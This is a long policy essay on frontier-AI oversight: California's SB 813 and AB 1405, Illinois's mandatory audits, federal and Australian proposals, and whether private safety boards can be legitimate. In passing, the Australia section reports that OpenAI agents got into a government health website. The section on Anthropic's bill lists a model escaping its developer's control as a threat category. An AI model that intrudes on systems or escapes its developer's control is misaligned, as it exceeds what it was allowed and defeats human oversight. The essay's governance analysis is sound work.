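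The differences in the last column would have mattered to the hospital's claim. Under the March 2025 version, the developer could have defeated the claim by proving that an approved private body had certified the model at the time of the break-in. Under the May version, the hospital could still have won, but it would have had to overcome the presumption with evidence that the developer probably held. Under the final law, the developer can show the court a favourable audit, and the hospital can reply that the auditor never tested for break-ins.

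Liability protection would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, and the final law offers no comparable reward. But companies could have gained this large legal benefit through a private reviewer they chose and paid. A lenient reviewer could have attracted clients because its certificate would have protected them as well as a strict reviewer's. Dropping the protection was probably wise unless the state was also willing to assign reviewers and re-check their work.

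The proposal for a commission lasted until late August 2026. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 1 July hearing, describes a commission of seven members serving four-year terms. Two would have come from AI businesses, one large and one small. The other five would have been an academic expert on AI safety, one representative each of civil society and workers, and the attorney general and the president of the state accountancy board, or their deputies. The commission would have written minimum standards for compliance with state law and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond it.

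An amendment on 24 August deleted the commission and gave its remaining work to the Government Operations Agency. The bill passed the Assembly six days later by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate accepted the changes with no votes against.

Deleting the commission affects accountability more than the small change in the bill's title suggests. The seven-member state commission would have had to deliberate in public under the Bagley-Keene Act, whereas a secretary who decides alone holds no meetings for the public to attend. The commission would also have guaranteed seats for workers and civil society, whom the agency now has to consult only "as appropriate". But an existing agency can start sooner, and the public can more easily blame one official for a bad designation than seven part-time members.

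A further amendment on 26 August narrowed what an auditor checks. An audit had previously assessed whether an AI system met state law's minimum requirements for safety, effectiveness, reliability or security. Under the final text, it assesses the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law, and a company could have all of these in place and still build a dangerous model.

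Many descriptions of the law are out of date. For example, the summary in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), marked as verified on 15 September, still describes the deleted commission as designating IVOs and charging fees, although the correct text appears further down the same page. The chaptered version is the best place to start for understanding how the law works, since even July's careful committee analysis describes a different institution.

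### Registered auditors under AB 1405

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. Its final text, given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that state law requires. Registration is thus a compulsory licence for these audits, unlike the optional mark of expertise that SB 813 creates.

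AB 1405's independence rules are more concrete than SB 813's. An auditor may not:

- audit a company if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable fee does not count as such a tie;
- evaluate controls that it designed, built or ran for that company;
- assign someone who worked for the company on the same subject in the previous 12 months;
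- let a member of the audit team seek or accept a job there while the audit is going on.

An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version lets an auditor start negotiating the day after the work ends, so the hope of a job can still influence the report. Licensed accountants may follow their profession's rules instead, and the state accountancy board handles complaints about them.

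AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the company a signed report on the results, the evidence behind them and any important gaps in access, but it does not require anyone to publish the report. The public sees the auditor's registration, qualifications and a description of its methods, with trade secrets removed.

Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the attorney general. This is the closest thing in the two laws to a complaint procedure against a private reviewer. The hospital could use it if the auditor owned shares in the developer, but would have no right to an answer or a new audit.

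AB 1405 also fills a small part of the gap in SB 53's protection for whistleblowers who work for outside assessors. An auditor's employee can now report the auditor's violations of AB 1405 to the attorney general or the labour commissioner, and the auditor may not retaliate. The protection does not cover a report that the AI company's model is dangerous, unless the auditor has also broken the law.

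Companies will need the registry only if some other law or a customer demands an audit. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the bills were a "first step" towards a system with "more required or expected audits". OpenAI also welcomed the bills but said it would prefer a federal requirement.

### The audits that Illinois requires

Illinois has already made annual audits compulsory for companies that develop the largest AI models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start of the audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first US law to require such audits every year. The attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $3 million.

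Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed before final passage, the developer hires an outside auditor, who must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. Anthropic therefore could not hire Goodfire, in which it owns a stake, but OpenAI could. It is less clear whether free use of a company's models would give an assessor such as METR a financial interest in that company.

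The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties under the law, which include following its own published safety framework. None of the assessors in OpenAI's November programme has that job. But a developer with an undemanding framework can pass the audit easily.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must describe the auditor's methods, the information it saw and its conflicts of interest, so readers get most of the terms of engagement as well as the findings. The developer makes the redactions, and the engrossed text provides no neutral reviewer to challenge them. The state's emergency-management agency and attorney general have a right to the redacted report on request, but no express right to the full one. If they obtain the full report anyway, the public-records law does not apply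 to it or to the auditor's working papers.

Illinois gives the public a regular document that California's two laws do not. The company still chooses the auditor and makes the first decision about what to keep secret, so the attorney general's willingness to question a suspiciously clean report will matter a great deal.

### The FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's bill and Australia's plan

Congress could soon replace the state laws or add to them. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would put the development and deployment of frontier AI under federal oversight. Representative Jay Obernolte's press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), names three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, who introduced the bill on 23 July. In September it was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's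 *US HB9925* (2026).

Accounts of the bill's main requirement differ. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that large developers would have to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. Rubio-Licht, citing Politico, says evaluators would be embedded in the companies' development work. An embedded evaluator might see a problem before release, while an auditor typically checks records after the fact.

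The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that the sponsors want uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules. The bill grew out of a broader draft from June, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft's wording could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would also have given CAISI a permanent basis in statute. It is only a rough guide to the FRONTIER Act. But if a federal law displaced Illinois's audits before they began, the public would lose information unless that law had a publication rule at least as strong as Illinois's.

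Anthropic has offered Congress its own bill, which it did not at first make public. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, a critical article based on Politico's reporting, independent evaluators under the Commerce Department would judge whether a model posed an imminent risk. The government could block the model only if the risk both involved a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Only the Commerce Department could request a halt, which a federal judge in Washington would have to order.

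This design is constitutionally cautious, since private evaluators would supply evidence but an official and a judge would decide. Its weakness is its high threshold, which the break-in at one hospital would probably not meet even if several patients died. The government would then have to rely on other laws. "Imminent" could also be hard to prove before a model's release, when nobody has yet used it to attack anything. Amodei's June essay, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, appeared to ask for more. He wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any model that did not meet "high standards of safety", as it does with aircraft.

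The companies might also pay the evaluators. The policy framework that Anthropic published with that essay would partly offset this by letting evaluators publish their own review, including whether the company's redactions were appropriate. They could criticise the company freely as long as they protected confidential information. Anthropic describes its bill as a version of that framework, so it is worth checking whether any text that reaches a committee includes the freedom to publish.

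Australia plans to create a new public regulator for frontier AI companies. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the government announced the plan on 10 November, along with the findings of a review into OpenAI agents that had got into a government health website. Companies would have to keep their models secure, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and adapt to new standards. The regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide expertise.

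| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's bill | Australia's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public supervision | Federal oversight under national standards | The Commerce Department oversees evaluators | A new regulator enforces the duties |
| Private reviewer | Independent auditors, or embedded evaluators in one account | Independent evaluators | Independent evaluators, still undefined |
| Who pays the reviewer | Probably the developer, as under Illinois's law | Possibly the developer | Undecided |
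| Power to halt a model | Not among the subjects in the sponsors' summary | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Not announced |

Australia's plan is the clearest about who will enforce the rules, but it has no draft legislation yet. The government has not decided which companies the plan would cover, what evaluators could see or how quickly a company must report an incident. It is also considering limits on how officials may use what a company tells them about its incidents. These limits could encourage companies to be candid, as the American nuclear regulator's promise of confidentiality did. They could also weaken the penalties if a company could protect itself by reporting a failure that investigators were about to find.

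## What would make a private board legitimate?

A law can make companies obey a private board, but that does not show that the board ought to have that power. A body is legitimate if it has a justified claim to decide, so that the people it affects have good reason to accept its decisions even when they disagree. Accountability alone does not make a board legitimate. In the hospital example, a board that answered fully to the company would still need some right to decide what risks the hospital's patients must face.

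Public trust differs from legitimacy because people can trust a body that doesn't deserve it. Websites displayed TRUSTe's privacy seal to reassure customers during years when TRUSTe was skipping the annual checks it had promised.

### Three sources of legitimacy

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy in 1999, and Vivien Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a third:

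- Input legitimacy comes from who takes part. Citizens participate or choose representatives, and the people in charge respond to them.
- Output legitimacy comes from results. An AI board would earn it by stopping dangerous models and letting safe ones through.
- Throughput legitimacy comes from how the body makes its decisions, and in particular from whether the process is accountable, transparent, inclusive and open.

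Scholars often assume that good results (output) can make up for little participation (input), and vice versa. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, explain that a good process (throughput) cannot make up for a lack of either, although a bad one can discredit both. Open meetings, published minutes and complaint procedures mostly provide throughput legitimacy. A private board could adopt all of them and still have no good answer when a patient asks who gave it the right to decide.

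In *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, the legal scholar Julia Black studies the more practical problem of how private regulators win acceptance. They need it more than public agencies do, because they must persuade companies to change their behaviour, often without the state's help. But the groups they must persuade want different things, and a change that satisfies one may alienate another. SAFA would face this problem from the start. Its founders want common standards, while Meta, according to ETV Bharat, holds that no common overseer, public or private, should govern it. Developers of open models want a say in the rules, and many members of the public want the government to write them.

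Black does not try to determine when a regulator deserves to be accepted. She also warns that regulators may manipulate how legitimate they appear, so a board's popularity is weak evidence that it has the right to decide.

### The case for private boards

Supporters of private boards rely on four premises, and each supports a somewhat different kind of board.

The most familiar premise is that the companies have the knowledge. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), by a member of INPO's advisory board, argues that nuclear self-regulation worked because the industry supplied the best experts. Review by people who don't know what to look for can be worse than none. But the article concedes that AI companies will not want to lend their key engineers, and suggests hiring engineers who care about alignment and paying them well.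 If a private board can do that, a well-funded public agency could too, although government pay scales would make it harder. The premise therefore shows that a board needs experts, but not that companies should control it.

Speed is a better argument at the moment. SAFA's founders hope to launch it by early 2027, whereas California has until 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs, and Illinois's audits start in 2028. Governments can act faster, but not always well. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both companies objected that the measures were excessive (Eastland and Cook, *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*), and officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations (Ramzanali and Lenhart,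 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). A private board with published rules could be nearly as quick and much more predictable.

Supporters also point out that companies release models in many countries at once, while a national regulator's powers mostly stop at the border. In November 2026 six governments and ten AI companies signed a declaration in Paris, acknowledging that no state, company or international organisation could manage the risks alone. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. A private board can work across borders, but only with companies that agree to cooperate, whereas a state can compel any foreign company that wants customers there. Piper Alderman notes that Australia's planned rules, for instance,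 would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate there.

The fourth premise, that private boards are insulated from political control, matters much more since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. The president could therefore dismiss the members of a new AI board at will, whatever protection Congress tried to give them.

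### Gadinis's accounting model

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wants an independent private body to write AI safety standards and trained auditors to check companies against them. He thinks the companies have already built much of what such a body would inspect. Microsoft, for example, has internally reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive uses since 2019, and one review led it to refuse to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. But no independent party checks that companies follow these procedures as described.

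His model is international accounting, where a private standard-setter became independent in stages:

1. In 1973 the accounting profession's own bodies founded a committee in London to write standards. It remained a club for about 25 years.
2. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed.
3. In 2001 a new board replaced it. Its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control.
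4. In 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over appointments but no say over the standards themselves.

More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use these standards. This is an impressive precedent, but it depends on public power. The club reformed because the SEC had something it wanted, and the standards spread because governments made them compulsory. SAFA's founders have faced no comparable demand, since the White House asked them only to agree among themselves.

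The analogy is also imperfect because accounting standards mainly govern how a company describes its finances, while an AI safety standard determines how much danger people outside the company must accept, which calls for a stronger mandate. And if Gadinis is right about *Slaughter*, the president controls the SEC too, so an American veto over appointments could become a White House veto. Sharing the veto among several countries' regulators would reduce that risk.

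Private status also does not protect a board from presidential pressure. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) describes how Trump threatened AI companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development. The White House Accord then seemed to approve their meetings on safety standards, but the morning after the signing, the FTC's chairman revealed an investigation into several signatories. Austin suspects that the administration will tolerate the coordination it likes and threaten antitrust enforcement against the rest. SAFA's founders would need courage to adopt a standard the president opposed.

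### Objections and replies

Austin's main objection is that nobody elected the people making these decisions. She quotes Sam Altman's view that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. The people who would suffer the bad things had no vote on that. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes the related criticism that the Accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. His earlier article, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), stresses that laboratories need to make decisions with the public interest in mind.

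Defenders can reply that the government isn't following the public's wishes either. Austin cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and she accuses officials of substituting their own preferences for the public's. The Los Angeles Times article concludes that the companies will have to build an oversight body themselves because government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly, whoever is president. This is a good argument for starting a private board now, but not for making it permanent. The 86% figure also suggests people want standards independent of the companies, which SAFA as planned would not provide.

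Another objection is that incumbents will write rules that suit themselves. 李 reports fears that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models. One reply is that SAFA would examine only the most capable models at first, so small developers would avoid the cost. A second is that incumbents shape public rules too, if Gadinis is right that the European Union's AI Act largely copied the internal systems companies had already built. But a rival can usually comment on a public rule and challenge it in court, and elected legislators can repeal it, whereas a private board's rules have these safeguards only if its founders provide them.

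The most serious political objection is that companies may use a board to forestall legislation. In *Slippery slop*, former FTC chair Lina Khan draws a parallel with the self-governance projects that Meta began around 2018, which she thinks were meant more to keep government away than to restrain the company. She adds that jury trials have since revealed that Meta concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

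AI companies can answer that they have asked for regulation. Stan reports that SAFA's founders originally wanted federal oversight, and Anthropic has drafted a bill that would bind Anthropic itself. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that developers would have to test their models and publish safety plans, and that outside evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. But the bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. A company can sincerely want a federal law and also want it to displace stricter rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

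Outsiders cannot easily establish the companies' motives, so it is more useful to look at their commitments. SAFA's charter could require it to hand over any task that a law later gives to a public agency, and forbid its members from citing SAFA as a reason not to legislate. If the founders refused both terms, Khan's suspicion would look much more justified.

Ramzanali and Lenhart don't reject all self-regulation. They point out that FINRA rests on nearly a century of securities law and enforces statutes passed by Congress as well as the industry's own rules. Graham Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) likewise gives self-regulatory bodies a narrow role under public oversight. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, competition and data. Gadinis's objection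 applies to that agency too, since the president could dismiss its leaders. Critics of private boards therefore explain well where a mandate should come from, but they still need a way to protect the agency that receives it.

### Can better membership and procedures help?

Reformers have proposed several ways to make a private board more legitimate, and an expiry date is another possibility. These measures provide different kinds of legitimacy, and the founding companies could easily undo some of them.

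| Repair | What it supplies | Could the founders reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public-interest majority | Some throughput, because more groups take part; little input unless the public has a say in choosing them | Yes, if they choose the members or can amend the bylaws |
| Appointment by outsiders | Throughput, through impartiality; also some input if elected governments choose | Not alone, if outsiders must approve changes to the charter |
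| Citizens' panel | Input | Yes, by ignoring its advice or ending its funding |
| Published reasons | Throughput | They could stop future publication but not withdraw past reasons |
| Expiry date | Nothing directly, but it forces a review of the results | Yes, by letting the board lapse |

A public-interest majority raises the problem of who represents the public. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that because people disagree about what the public interest requires, it matters who decides and how others can challenge the decision. Suppose SAFA has nine directors, five of them from outside the industry. If the founders pick all nine, they can choose five outsiders who will go along with them, perhaps retired executives or academics with consulting income.

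Appointment by outsiders makes this much harder. A founding member of Meta's Oversight Board admits in Just Security to being one of the many first members Meta chose. The member recommends open nominations, with the oversight body making the final choice. That removes the company's influence over new members, but a board that picks its own successors still has no mandate from the public. A veto like the one in accounting is better because elected governments back at least some of the regulators who hold it. SAFA could write such a veto into its charter and apply it to any amendment of that clause.

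Citizens' panels come closest to supplying input, but companies can confine them to unimportant questions. Anthropic once helped gather chatbot rules from a representative sample of Americans. *Why Most Efforts Towards Democratic AI Fall Short* objects that the rules influenced only part of the model's training and no other development decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* uses the term "participation-washing" for consultations whose organisers keep complete control of the outcome.

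Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* partly defends imperfect consultation. Early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected this without discarding the constitutions. But citizens had some means of changing those constitutions, while a company's panel usually cannot change its own terms.

A panel of randomly chosen citizens would be most useful if it considered a question of values and the board had to respond to its answer. Its members could not easily judge test logs, but they could judge how much risk of cyberattacks on hospitals is acceptable in return for earlier access to a useful model. The board could then apply the panel's answer to the evidence. If the board departed from that answer, it could publish its reasons so that the panel could check whether the board had considered its view.

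A board's expiry date needs careful drafting. The Oversight Board is funded through 2028, which in effect gives it an expiry date that suits Meta, since the company can decline to pay more. A better clause would end a board's authority after four years unless an outside group renewed it. It would also keep the AI company's promise not to release uncleared models in force until a successor was ready, so the founders would gain nothing by letting the board lapse.

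### A closed board that is right and an open board that fails

Suppose SAFA's testing panel consists of excellent scientists. In two years they block three models, all from companies outside SAFA. They are right each time, because each model would have helped someone make a biological weapon. They publish nothing, to keep the details secret.

The panel's results are very good, but outsiders can't tell, because the evidence of its success is that an attack didn't happen. The three developers would see the same pattern if the founders were using SAFA to hold back their rivals. Schmidt and Wood consider a sound process essential when results are uncertain in the short term and citizens are far removed from the decisions, and both conditions apply here. The panel's three decisions should stand, since reversing them would endanger people. But nobody should give the panel more power until independent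 specialists have read its files and confirmed its reasons in public.

Suppose Congress creates a five-member board that meets in public, hears from citizens and publishes everything it safely can. Three of its members hope for jobs in the industry, and they clear every model by three votes to two. The procedures look good, but the majority is not responding to the public, and patients are no safer than before. Still, because the board works openly, voters and legislators can read the two dissenters' warnings and find out what went wrong and who was responsible.

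The same board could also have five honest members and still be ignored. If they vote to delay a model, the company can release it the next day, because the statute lets the board only advise. The board has a sound claim to be heard but cannot protect anyone. The NTSB was in a similar position when the road-safety regulator did not carry out the NTSB's recommendation on self-assessments. Congress would have to give the board power over releases, because more public participation would not solve this problem.

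A patient would have good reason to prefer the closed experts for one urgent decision, but the open board has the better claim to legitimacy as a permanent institution, because the public can detect its failures and has some lawful way to correct them. That advantage shrinks if the president, who appoints and can dismiss its members, wants lenient decisions.
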